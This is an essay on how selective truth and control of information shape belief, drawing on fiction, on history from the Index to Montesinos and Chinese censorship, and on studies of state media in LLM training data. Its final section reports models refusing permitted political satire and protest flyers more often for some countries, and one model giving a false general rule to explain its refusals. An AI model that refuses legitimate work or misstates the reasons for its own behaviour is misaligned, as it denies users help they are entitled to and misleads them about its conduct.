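The witches in Shakespeare's *Macbeth* earn trust by telling Macbeth, a Scottish general, something that is already true. They greet him as Thane of Cawdor and future king. Macbeth believes the Thane of Cawdor is alive and prosperous, but the king has already condemned that man for treason and given Macbeth the title. Messengers bring the news moments later, and Macbeth asks himself how the witches' message can be evil if it began with a truth. His companion Banquo, in Folger Shakespeare Library's *Macbeth*, warns that "instruments of darkness tell us truths" about trifles in order to betray us in serious matters. Macbeth goes on to murder the king, while Banquo, who heard the same words, takes no part.

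After taking the crown, Macbeth returns to the witches for reassurance. Apparitions warn him to beware the nobleman Macduff. They also tell him that no one born of woman will harm him and that no one will defeat him until Birnam Wood comes to his castle at Dunsinane. The first message is the warning he needs, but the second convinces him that Macduff cannot hurt him. He still decides to kill Macduff to be doubly sure, but learns that Macduff has fled. The attacking soldiers then carry branches cut from the wood to hide their numbers, and Macduff reveals that he was "untimely ripped" from his mother's womb. In the Folger Shakespeare Library text, Macbeth says that the fiend "lies like truth" and curses those who "palter with us in a double sense".

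The witches palter by using sentences with two meanings. Macbeth assumes the ordinary meaning because it is the one he wants, and he has no other account of the future to compare with theirs. In contrast, any reader could have looked up the facts that Lorillard, the cigarette company, left out.

In Robert Jordan's fantasy series *The Wheel of Time*, which began in 1990, the Aes Sedai are an order of women who use magic and cannot deliberately lie. Each holds a rod that makes her oath physically binding and swears to speak no word that is not true. The order adopted the oath to win public trust, but people in the novels warn each other that the truth an Aes Sedai tells may not be the truth you think you hear. She can answer a slightly different question, or make a true general remark and let the listener apply it to the specific case. She can also repeat a falsehood she believes, because the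 oath, like the traditional definition of lying, depends on the speaker's belief.

Many characters in Jordan's novels know how the Aes Sedai mislead people and are suspicious even of their plain statements, so the oath has won the order less trust than it hoped for. The oath also helps the Black Ajah, a secret faction whose members have used the rod to remove it and can lie outright to colleagues who think this impossible. A ban on false statements doesn't prevent paltering, and it makes lies more believable from anyone who evades it.

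### The hidden book and the Grand Inquisitor

In Umberto Eco's *The Name of the Rose* (1980), a monk restricts access to a book to control what people think laughter means. The novel is set in an Italian abbey in 1327. Only the librarian and his assistant may enter the library, a labyrinth, and the librarian decides whether monks may read the books they request. Jorge, an old blind monk, has hidden what seems to be the only surviving copy of the second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, on comedy, and has poisoned its pages. He can tolerate peasants laughing at a carnival, but he fears that Aristotle's approval would make laughter respectable and weaken the fear of God, because scholars of the time treated Aristotle as an authority on almost everything.

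William of Baskerville, the friar investigating deaths at the abbey, works out much of the book's argument before he opens it, from clues in other works and from what people have tried to hide. Like the sceptical audience in the unravelling result, he learns from silence. But he never reads the whole book, because Jorge starts eating the pages, and in the struggle a fire breaks out and destroys the library. Jorge's plan depends on there being no other copy.

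The Grand Inquisitor in Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880) wants to control how people interpret Christ's message. In a story that Ivan Karamazov tells his brother Alyosha, Christ returns to sixteenth-century Seville, and the Inquisitor, an aged cardinal, has him arrested. The Inquisitor tells Christ that he has no right to add to what he said long ago. In the Inquisitor's view, the Church now decides what the message means, and Christ could only cause trouble.

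The Inquisitor presents this as kindness. He says most people find it agonising to choose between good and evil for themselves. He predicts that they will bring the Church even the most painful secrets of their conscience and gladly accept its answers, and that only the few rulers who know the truth will be unhappy.

The only evidence that people want this is the word of the Inquisitor, who rules them. He had almost a hundred heretics burned the day before, so fear may explain much of the obedience he sees in Seville. Steven Lukes's critics similarly argued that an observer cannot easily tell contentment from submission. Ivan's story does not settle the question. Christ answers only with a kiss, and Alyosha objects that the Inquisitor does not speak for the whole Church. Still, the Inquisitor describes a danger that better access to facts would not remove, because his subjects could have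 every document and still ask him what to think.

### Told and not told

The children in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* (2005) grow up at Hailsham, an English boarding school. They are clones, and as adults they will donate their organs until they die. The staff do not keep this entirely secret. Miss Lucy, a teacher who thinks the children deserve a plainer account, says they have been "told and not told". She tells them they will never become film stars or work in supermarkets, because their lives are already planned. She leaves the school soon afterwards.

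Tommy, one of the pupils, later suggests that the staff timed each piece of information so that the children were always slightly too young to understand it. Kathy, the narrator, is unsure that anyone planned it so carefully. But she remembers that the first proper lessons about sex also covered the donations, and that the children paid more attention to the sex. The staff had told them about the donations, but in a way that made the fact hard to notice and harder to understand. By the time the children could have been shocked by it, they felt they had always known.

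Ishiguro's characters grow up with almost no outside source of information. They have no parents, and the adults they trust decide what to tell them. They also avoid the subject among themselves because it embarrasses them. As adults, Kathy and Tommy visit Madame, who used to collect the pupils' artwork, to ask if they can put off their donations. There they also meet Miss Emily, the former head of the school, who admits that the staff sometimes kept things from the children and lied to them. She defends this as the only way to give them a childhood. Her argument has some force, since parents also wait to tell children frightening things, but parents normally do so to prepare a child for an independent life, which Hailsham's pupils will never have.

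### Falsified records and distraction

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the best-known novel about control over information, the government relies mainly on falsifying records rather than on selective truth. Winston Smith works at the Ministry of Truth, where he rewrites old newspaper articles to match the government's current claims. When the government is about to cut the chocolate ration from 30 grams to 20 after promising not to, Winston replaces the promise with a warning that a cut will probably be necessary. The news then reports that crowds have thanked the country's leader for raising the ration to 20 grams.

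Falsifying the record in this way takes constant work, because a single surviving original can expose it. Winston once held a newspaper photograph showing that three disgraced politicians had confessed to crimes they could not have committed, and he destroyed it out of fear. Lorillard did not need to destroy the original article, because its advertisement misled people even though they could read the article in full. Orwell's government also relies on surveillance, torture and fear, so its success in the novel is weak evidence of what altered records could do on their own.

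In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the government has less need to hide things because few people want to look. It conditions children from infancy to like their planned lives, and keeps adults occupied with casual sex, immersive films and a pleasant drug called soma. It still censors some works. Mustapha Mond, one of the world's rulers, keeps the Bible in a safe and forbids publication of a biology paper that might make people question the purpose of their society. But access to banned works would achieve little by itself. When an outsider reads *Romeo and Juliet* aloud to Helmholtz Watson, a gifted and discontented writer, Watson bursts out laughing at the idea of parents forcing a daughter to marry.

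*Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Brave New World* suggest different answers to whether people would use uncensored information if they could get it. Orwell's Winston risks his life to get a forbidden book, while most of Huxley's characters would not read one even if it were in front of them. Economists later tested the question in a field experiment in Beijing.

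## How churches, governments and news monopolies controlled what people knew

Experiments like the one in Beijing are rare. Most evidence about control over information comes from history, where nobody randomly assigned people to read a banned book. Historians can usually establish who controlled which information, but they have much more trouble showing how that control affected people.

### Restricting books and the right to explain them

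In the sixteenth century, when books were being printed in thousands of copies, the Catholic Church tried to control both who could read them and who could say what they meant. In 1546 the Council of Trent, the assembly of bishops that organised the Catholic response to the Protestant Reformation, decreed that nobody should rely on their own judgement to interpret the Bible in a way that contradicted the Church's interpretation. The same decree barred printers from publishing books on sacred subjects without the author's name and a bishop's approval.

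Pope Paul IV issued the first Index of Forbidden Books for the whole Church in 1559, and a revised Index with ten general rules followed in 1564. Under the fourth rule, a layperson needed written permission from a bishop or inquisitor to have a Bible in an everyday language. The bishop or inquisitor was to consult the person's priest or confessor first. The stated reason for the rule was that such Bibles did more harm than good if anyone could have them. In 1757 the Church relaxed the rule for translations that Rome had approved or that carried notes by Catholic scholars.

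The Church could also change how people read a book without taking it away. In 1616 it suspended Copernicus's *On the Revolutions*, which argued that the Earth moves around the Sun, until it was corrected. The official corrections of 1620 were few, and mostly turned statements of fact about the Earth's motion into hypotheses. The astronomer Owen Gingerich later tracked down hundreds of surviving copies and found that most owners in Italy had made the changes, but few elsewhere had.

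Church control over books was strong where the Church and friendly rulers could inspect presses and bookshops. For about two centuries, printers in Italy published no complete Bible in Italian. Elsewhere the Index had little force and sometimes promoted the books it banned. Luther's German New Testament had been on sale for more than forty years by 1564, and Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian in Oxford, used the Index as a guide to books worth buying. *Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025) describes the Church of this period as suppressing vernacular texts. That description is too broad, because English Catholic exiles published their own New Testament at Rheims in 1582, with notes that answered Protestant readings.

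In *The Bias of Communication* (1951), the Canadian economic historian Harold Innis used the term "monopoly of knowledge" for a group's control of a society's main medium and the skills needed to use it. Medieval monasteries had such a monopoly because parchment was expensive, copying was slow and few people read Latin. Innis thought that such a monopoly encourages competition from a new medium at its edges, as when cheap paper and then printing competed with parchment. Engelsberg Ideas' *After the Eighth Great Power* similarly credits the press with weakening the Church's monopoly on religious truth and preparing the way for the Reformation.

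Innis's idea is better at explaining why the Church lost ground than where it did. Both Italy and Saxony had printing presses, but Saxony's ruler protected Luther, while Italian rulers mostly cooperated with the Inquisition. The Church also printed catechisms and the Index of banned books.

### Editing a true record

In the summer of 1870 Prince Leopold of Hohenzollern, a relative of the Prussian king, was a candidate for the Spanish throne. France protested, and on 12 July his family withdrew his name. The next day the French ambassador, Count Benedetti, stopped King Wilhelm I on the promenade at Ems, a spa town, and pressed him to promise that he would never approve such a candidacy again. Wilhelm refused. An official named Heinrich Abeken telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, and let him decide whether to inform the press.

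Bismarck's *Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch* prints the two texts together. In Abeken's, the king is still waiting for news from the prince's family when he talks to Benedetti. When it arrives, he sends an adjutant to tell Benedetti that he now has confirmation of the withdrawal and nothing further to say. Bismarck's press version omits the confirmation. In it, the ambassador makes his demand, and the king refuses to see him again and sends word that he has nothing further to say. Readers of Abeken's text could think that France had got what it wanted and the conversation was over, while readers of Bismarck's would think that the king had snubbed the ambassador. The snub was partly real, since Abeken gave Benedetti's demand as one reason the king would not receive him again.

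In his *Memoirs* (English extracts, 1906), Bismarck insists that he only struck out words from the Ems telegram. That is slightly untrue, because the press version opens with a clause, absent from the telegram, about Spain having officially told France of the withdrawal. The addition makes France's further demand look more unreasonable. But Bismarck explained quite accurately that the original read like part of a continuing negotiation, while the shortened text sounded final. He sent it to the newspapers and straight to Prussia's embassies, and told his dinner guests that it would act on the French like a red rag on a bull.

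France declared war on 19 July. The south German states fought on Prussia's side and joined the new German Empire in January 1871. According to Abeken and Bismarck's *Ems Dispatch, Bismarck's Edited Version*, the French took the text as proof that Wilhelm had rudely rejected a sincere attempt to settle the crisis, which is how Bismarck meant them to read it. But the edit probably did less to cause the war than its fame suggests. Bismarck had good reason to take credit for a war that Prussia won, and the French government had pressed for more after getting its main concession. Benedetti, who was at Ems, later wrote that nobody there had insulted anyone. Bismarck's successor, Leo von Caprivi, read the original telegram to the German parliament in 1892, more than two decades after the war began.

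### Owning the channel

In 1876, Western Union carried most American telegraph traffic, and the Associated Press sent its stories to newspapers over Western Union's wires. RosenblumTV calls them the Facebook and Google of the nineteenth century. In that year's presidential election, the Republican Rutherford B. Hayes faced the Democrat Samuel Tilden. A passage quoted on WordHelp describes Hayes's victory as history's first lesson in the danger of concentrated control over information. According to the passage, both organisations wanted Hayes to win, partly because he was a close friend of William Henry Smith, the Associated Press's main political operator, and partly because of the telegraph industry's long-standing special relationship with the Republicans. Later writers have added that Western Union let Hayes's side see the Democrats' telegrams.

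The motive and the opportunity are plausible, but it is hard to show that friendly news coverage decided the election. Tilden seemed to have won until Republicans challenged the returns from three southern states. According to American Heritage, boards in those states could throw out a county's vote for fraud or violence, and they threw out enough votes to give Hayes majorities. In Florida his lead was 45 votes. Both parties sent men south, and historians cited by American Heritage generally agree that the returns were confused enough to justify honest questions. A commission set up by Congress then awarded every disputed vote to Hayes, eight to seven along party lines. The contest was so close that news coverage could have changed the result, but so could many other things.

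Another story of hidden control over the same election is doubtful. It claims that Republicans secured the presidency in a secret deal at the Wormley Hotel by promising to withdraw federal troops from the South. The Rutherford B. Hayes Presidential Library's *Stubborn myth of corrupt deal regarding Hayes persists 150 years later* (2026) points out that the crisis was nearly over by the time of the meeting, which a Democrat who attended later called a "bluff session". The library has an obvious interest in Hayes's reputation, but its objection about timing is fair.

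Copies of telegrams from Western Union's files later leaked to the press and embarrassed the Democrats by showing that they had tried to buy the state boards too. A company that carries everyone's messages can do harm by keeping copies as well as by slanting the news, because whoever obtains the files can choose which messages to publish.

Nazi Germany controlled the means of communication far more completely. The government took over national broadcasting in 1933 and, according to Engelsberg Ideas, subsidised radios to half the usual price so that every household could hear the same broadcasts. But it made listening to foreign stations a crime when war began in 1939, which suggests that some Germans were not content with German stations.

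### Buying the gatekeepers

Peru in the 1990s had elections, courts, opposition parties and private television. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, left all of these in place and bribed the people in charge. He kept receipts and filmed the meetings so that anyone who betrayed him would also be incriminated. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000.

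| Who took the money | Typical bribe per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000, partly a guess |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest payments | over $3 million |

Channel 2 agreed, for $500,000 a month, to let Montesinos review each day's news before broadcast and to show nothing about any candidate for president or Congress without his written approval. A tabloid called El Tío charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $5,000 for a full-page article. Montesinos boasted that no channel had shown an opposition candidate's press conference and said it "never existed." These arrangements are examples of media capture, in which a government or private interest controls nominally independent media through payment, ownership or threat.

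McMillan and Zoido conclude from the size of the bribes that television was the strongest check on the government's power. They accept that television owners also required larger bribes than judges because they were richer, but note that the channels were deep in debt, which some people give as the reason their owners took the money so readily.

Their own explanation starts with bargaining power. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and five more to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. He had 69 opposition members to choose from, so if one asked for too much, he could go to another. But he needed every widely watched television channel, because any one of them could expose him to the whole country. Each owner could therefore hold out for a large share of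 what the arrangement was worth.

This weakens the inference from price to importance. A majority in Congress would have cost Montesinos less than silence on television even if both had been worth the same to him, so the ten-to-one gap in price does not show that television mattered ten times as much.

McMillan and Zoido therefore add a second argument, about what citizens can do together. Someone who learns that the government has broken the law gains little by protesting alone, and will hesitate unless she expects others to join in. A television broadcast, unlike a private rumour, gives her that expectation because everyone who sees it knows that many others have seen it too. McMillan and Zoido propose that control of the media was valuable to Montesinos by itself, while control of the judges added value only if he also controlled the media.

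The fall of Fujimori's government is consistent with this. On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman held a press conference and played a stolen tape of Montesinos paying another politician, Alberto Kouri, to change sides. Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers, was the one channel Montesinos had not bribed, and it showed the tape repeatedly. The large channels then broadcast it too, despite his threats. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, even though Montesinos's judges were still in place.

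Montesinos may have thought Channel N was too small to bother with. He dismissed its owner, the newspaper El Comercio, because it printed only 80,000 copies. Or he may have known that the paper's owners would refuse, since the family had run it for a century and valued its name. One collapse can't prove that V(0, 1) is zero, since many people already believed that Fujimori had rigged his re-election that May, and the tape gave them proof when they were ready to act on it.

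### Friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, distinguishes fear, which deters people by punishing them, from two gentler methods, friction and flooding. In her interview with Farrell for *China is weaponizing online distraction*, she describes friction as making information harder to find, for instance by slowing websites or moving results down a list. Flooding means posting so much other material that people lose sight of current events. Both methods rely on people's impatience. Stanford FSI's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* reports that she regards friction as a tax on information. People who are determined enough can still get the information, but most don't care enough to make the effort.

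Roberts also explains why a government might make information harder to reach instead of banning it. People who notice a ban learn that there is something worth hiding. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users learned to get round the censorship for the first time, and could then reach everything else that was blocked.

The best evidence on flooding comes from two years of emails that an anonymous blogger leaked in 2014 from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of fewer than half a million people. In the emails, government workers sent the office copies of social media posts they had written while posing as ordinary citizens. Journalists, academics and Chinese internet users believed that such writers, known as the "50-cent party" for their supposed fee per post, argued with the government's critics. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) tested this belief against 43,757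 of the posts in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*.

King and colleagues first read 200 posts chosen at random and found none that argued with anyone or taunted a foreign country. If 5 percent of all the posts had done so, the chance of drawing none would have been 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. They estimated that about 80 percent of the whole set was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Workers might have reported only their most loyal posts to the office, so the researchers also looked at everything written from 498 of the accounts. Of those posts, 6 percent were arguments and 51 percent were cheerleading. They found no sign that the writers were paid 50 cents a post. Nearly all the writers were government employees, who probably wrote the posts as part of their jobs.

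The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the Zhanggong office sent an email at 5.30 pm calling the violence terrorism. By 8 pm it had reported to its superiors that it had produced hundreds of posts about local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". Another burst followed a railway station explosion in Urumqi. King and colleagues infer that the posts are meant to change the subject when people might gather in the streets. The timing fits this explanation well, though they acknowledge they cannot establish the cause of every burst.

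Many of these posts would pass a fact-check, but they mislead readers about who wrote them and how many people really feel that way. Extrapolating from one district, King and colleagues estimate that the government writes about 448 million such posts a year across China. They analyzed what officials wrote, so their work doesn't show whether the posts distracted readers. The posts may also reach AI systems, since state-written text can end up in training data.

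### Rulers who would rather look competent than frightening

In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) describe a shift toward rulers who stay in power by persuading most citizens that they govern well, and who use violence sparingly because it would spoil that impression. They give an early example from Peru. When an aide suggested threatening to kill the television owner Baruch Ivcher, Montesinos reminded him of the trouble that killings had brought the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet and said, "We will not be so clumsy." Ivcher, who was born in Israel, instead lost his Peruvian citizenship and with it the legal right to own a channel.

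To test the idea, Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders of non-democracies who took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years. The share with more than ten political killings a year fell from 62 percent of leaders who took office in the 1980s to 28 percent of those who did so in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent for the 1970s group to 16 percent for the 2000s group. Better reporting of abuses in recent decades should have raised the later figures, so the true fall may be larger.

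Controlling information works best on people who have no other source. Guriev and Treisman's theory assumes that a small informed elite can see when a ruler is incompetent, while the wider public cannot. Opinion polls give this some support, since highly educated people are more critical of the government than others are in authoritarian countries, but less critical in democracies. The ruler then has to buy off or silence the elite before it can tell the public, and Montesinos spent his budget in roughly this way.

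The decline in violence is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Guriev and Treisman also credit rising education, human rights campaigns and international ties. Their data end in 2015, and the decline can reverse, as in the mass arrests they mention in Turkey after the failed coup of 2016. Vladimir Putin's Russia, one of their main examples, has since passed laws that imprison people for years for criticising the war in Ukraine.

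### Free access to uncensored news in Beijing

If censorship works mainly by making information harder to reach, making it easier to reach should undo the effect. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing. Tools for getting around the censorship were already available, at prices from nothing to $25 a month, but only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one. Chen and Yang set aside 331 students who already used such a tool and divided the other 1,476 at random. Two thirds received one of the best tools free for 18 months, starting in December 2015. Independently, two thirds were encouraged for four months to read foreign news.

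For two months, Chen and Yang encouraged students to read foreign news by sending them newsletters about which foreign sites existed and how their coverage differed from China's. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 for each of four quiz questions, whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese-language New York Times. Chen and Yang also gave some students the encouragement without the tool, to check whether the newsletters alone changed anyone's opinions, and found that they didn't.

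Free access alone had very little effect. Only 55 percent of the students offered just the tool activated it, while 86 percent of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated theirs within a week. Active users used the tool for Google, YouTube and social media, and fewer than 5 percent of them regularly looked at foreign news.

Encouragement changed this, mainly through the small payments. The newsletters had almost no effect on reading, so students had not simply been unaware of the sites. After the payments stopped, students who had received both the tool and the encouragement still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the New York Times than those with the tool alone. This was a sizable difference, since paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes. These students also read much more in weeks with news that China's media left out, such as the publication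 of the Panama Papers on offshore wealth. When the free subscription ended, 23 percent of them paid to renew it.

The reading changed what the students knew and thought. In a quiz on seven recent events that the Chinese media had not covered, those with both the tool and encouragement answered about 0.9 more questions correctly than the others, and they did no worse on events the media had covered. They rated their trust in the central government 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points, from 21 percent, but they were no more likely to say they had joined a protest. Chen and Yang also ranked all the students on the full range of outcomes, and the typical student in this group moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

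More information did not always make these students more accurate. They expected the Shanghai stock index to end 2017 at 3,046, and it ended at 3,307. They also overestimated American growth by more than the other students did. Chen and Yang caution that students can become more like people who already read foreign news without getting closer to the truth.

Chen and Yang think few students had wanted foreign news because most underestimated what it would tell them, and that the students learned its value by reading it. They can't rule out that the students merely formed a habit. Fear seems a weak explanation for the initial lack of interest, since $2.50 was enough to overcome it. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang says, "We need to tell people where to look." But whoever does this also chooses what to show them. The researchers chose the newspaper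 and the quiz questions, and different choices might have produced different opinions.

Very little of the new knowledge spread. If a student read foreign news and learned of a censored event, her roommate became about 13 percentage points more likely to know of it. When Chen and Yang put this rate into a simple model, giving many more students free access still did not inform the rest. If every student also received the encouragement, the whole student body would learn the news. The model makes the large assumption that the government's behaviour stays fixed, but a government that noticed would probably tighten its controls. The students were also an elite group, and about a quarter dropped out before the final survey, though they were similar to those who stayed.

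### The trouble with learning from famous cases

Most of these controllers concentrated on widely used sources and left alone those that seemed too small to matter. Montesinos ignored newspapers with small print runs, and the Chinese government tolerated tools that few people bought. Accurate records exposed both Montesinos and Bismarck, but these two cases do not prove that the truth always comes out.

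The cases can't support this conclusion, because they became known through exposure. Scholars can study Montesinos because he filmed his own crimes and then lost power. An intelligence chief who kept no tapes and retired peacefully would not appear in the literature. Famous cases can also exaggerate how much such control achieves. People remember the Ems telegram because a war followed it, but officials have shortened countless other telegrams to no effect. A reader who knows only the famous cases doesn't know how many others are missing.

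It helps to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. Chen and Yang did this by assigning students at random. Guriev and Treisman came closer to it than a collection of anecdotes can, because they counted every leader who met their definition. But that definition required five years in power, so it left out any ruler whose attempt to manage information failed quickly. Their data can show that surviving autocrats now kill and imprison fewer people, but not how often rulers who rely on managing information survive.

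## How training, tuning and hidden instructions shape an AI system's answers

Articles that Chinese officials scripted for newspaper readers now influence AI systems made in the United States, because developers collected the articles from the web as training data. Developers can also bias a model's answers later, on purpose or by accident, through post-training or the system prompt.

### Training data

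In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence through six studies. The team included Margaret Roberts, the political scientist who described censorship by friction and flooding. They started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles based on central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought.

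In the first study, they looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set made from a large archive of web pages. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an official article that human readers would generally suspect copying. About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching pages.

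*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' summary for a general audience in Good Authority, reports that official text is 41 times more common in the training set than Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio counts copies of official text anywhere on the web, but only pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12, which is still large.

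Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so in the second study Waight and colleagues tested the models indirectly. They picked 20-word phrases typical of the official articles, gave the models the first ten words and checked the continuation. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic reproduced the rest almost exactly for between 3 and nearly 10 percent of the phrases. They completed the official phrases at least as often as common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, even though the official ones were harder to predict. The official phrases were therefore very probably in the training data.

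Text in the training data doesn't necessarily affect a model's answers, so the third study trained a model on additional text and measured how its answers changed. It used Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to modify and which had been trained on very little Chinese. The researchers trained one copy further on scripted news, another on unscripted news about the same topics from state-controlled media, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then asked 144 questions in Chinese about China. After training on about 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

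The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so, which suggests that the official scripting had an effect beyond that of training on more Chinese text. After 64,000 examples, the copy trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country, while the original and the copy trained on ordinary web pages answered that it was autocratic.

The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers changed, but not how much. It is also a poor guide to commercial models. The scripted articles came near the end of training, when text tends to affect a model more, whereas a commercial developer would mix them into a far larger collection.

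Waight and colleagues therefore turned to commercial models in the fourth study and asked the same questions in Chinese and in English. A model's answers usually draw more on training data in the language of the question, so official Chinese text should influence the Chinese answers more. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that had been translated to hide their original language. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. When an AI model did the judging, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8 to 88.2 percent across four OpenAI and Anthropic models. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

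The sixth study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. A government that controls the media in such a country influences much of what anyone writes in that language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured its rulers than the answers in English did. In the freest countries, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

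This last result is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. The researchers ruled out some alternatives. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so these languages do not simply produce kinder answers about every government. They accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all six together. That seems right, although nobody outside the companies can check the most important step, how commercial developers used the text. The models in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated their early 2025 cross-country audit with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries and found the same pattern.

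The researchers found no evidence that governments had meant to influence AI models. Officials wanted to persuade newspaper readers, and the effect on AI was a by-product. Other institutions can have a similar effect without any political aim. When Waight and colleagues asked AI models about childhood vaccination, they found signs that the schedules published by national health authorities had influenced the answers.

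Governments now have a reason to deliberately get their own text into AI training data, and they have an advantage over independent newspapers in doing so. State outlets often let anyone read their articles for free, while the New York Times has gone to court to keep AI companies from using its journalism. Newspapers have good reasons to protect their work, but each one that succeeds leaves official text as a larger share of the material available for training.

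Users are unlikely to notice any of this. Readers of a party newspaper know who publishes it, but a chatbot's answer doesn't show that some of its wording came from a government. Bilingual users could ask in both languages and compare the answers, but few have any reason to.

### Post-training and refusals

Anyone who publishes enough text can affect training data, but for most commercial models only the developer can do the post-training. Governments, customers and critics can pressure the developer, which may affect which requests the model refuses.

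The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tests ten models from six companies. The Board rules on disputed posts on Meta's platforms, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. Meta had no role in the research, which included one of its models.

The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It picked four targets in each place, such as the leader or the government as a whole. It asked every model for a protest flyer criticising each target and a limerick satirising it, and made each request five times, for a total of about 2,000 requests per group of places. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where such criticism is legal.

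On average, the models refused 14 percent of the requests about permissive places and 34 percent of those about restrictive ones. The Board's discussion gives both rates for eight of the models:

| Model | Developer | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
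| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

Three of these models show almost no gap, so a developer can evidently avoid it. One of the three comes from Google, whose other model has one of the larger gaps. The average tendency therefore depends heavily on the model, and users of a product built on one of these models may not know which one it uses.

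The explanations for the refusals were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes with the explanation that it could not make such material about any political leader. But it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Someone who asked only about Xi would have thought the rule applied to all leaders. The Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of what caused it.

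The Board lists bias in the training data, side effects of post-training, deliberate restrictions and combinations of these as possible causes, but does not say which is responsible. Local law alone does not explain the pattern. Taiwan does not punish such criticism, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan and only 7.5 percent of those about the other four permissive places. China, however, objects to much of what people say about Taiwan.

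Some of the difference may come from caution about users' safety. The Board also asked the models whether there were good reasons to join a protest. When they answered no, 57 percent of the rationales for restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive places. Such a warning is sensible for someone in Bangkok, but the refusals also affect people who face no such risk. The Board points out that demonstrators in Brisbane might get less help with protest material about China or Saudi Arabia, even though making it is legal there.

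The gap was also specific to critical material. Models refused to give a yes-or-no opinion 41 percent of the time for both groups, and they refused nearly all requests involving violence. But a model that answers can still favour one side. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions on the Chinese authorities were favourable, compared with only 2 percent of DeepSeek-R1's opinions on the Turkish authorities.

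### When the law tells developers what to restrict

In China, regulation is a more obvious candidate for the cause. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public any service that could influence opinion. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 services had completed the required registration by November 2025.

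In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They chose subjects that the government had censored on social media or Wikipedia, or that Human Rights Watch had covered, and generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

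All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If training data explained the gap, because decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese web, the language of the question should have mattered more. The gap also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions. If weaker technology or different customers were responsible, the Chinese models should have done badly on those questions too.

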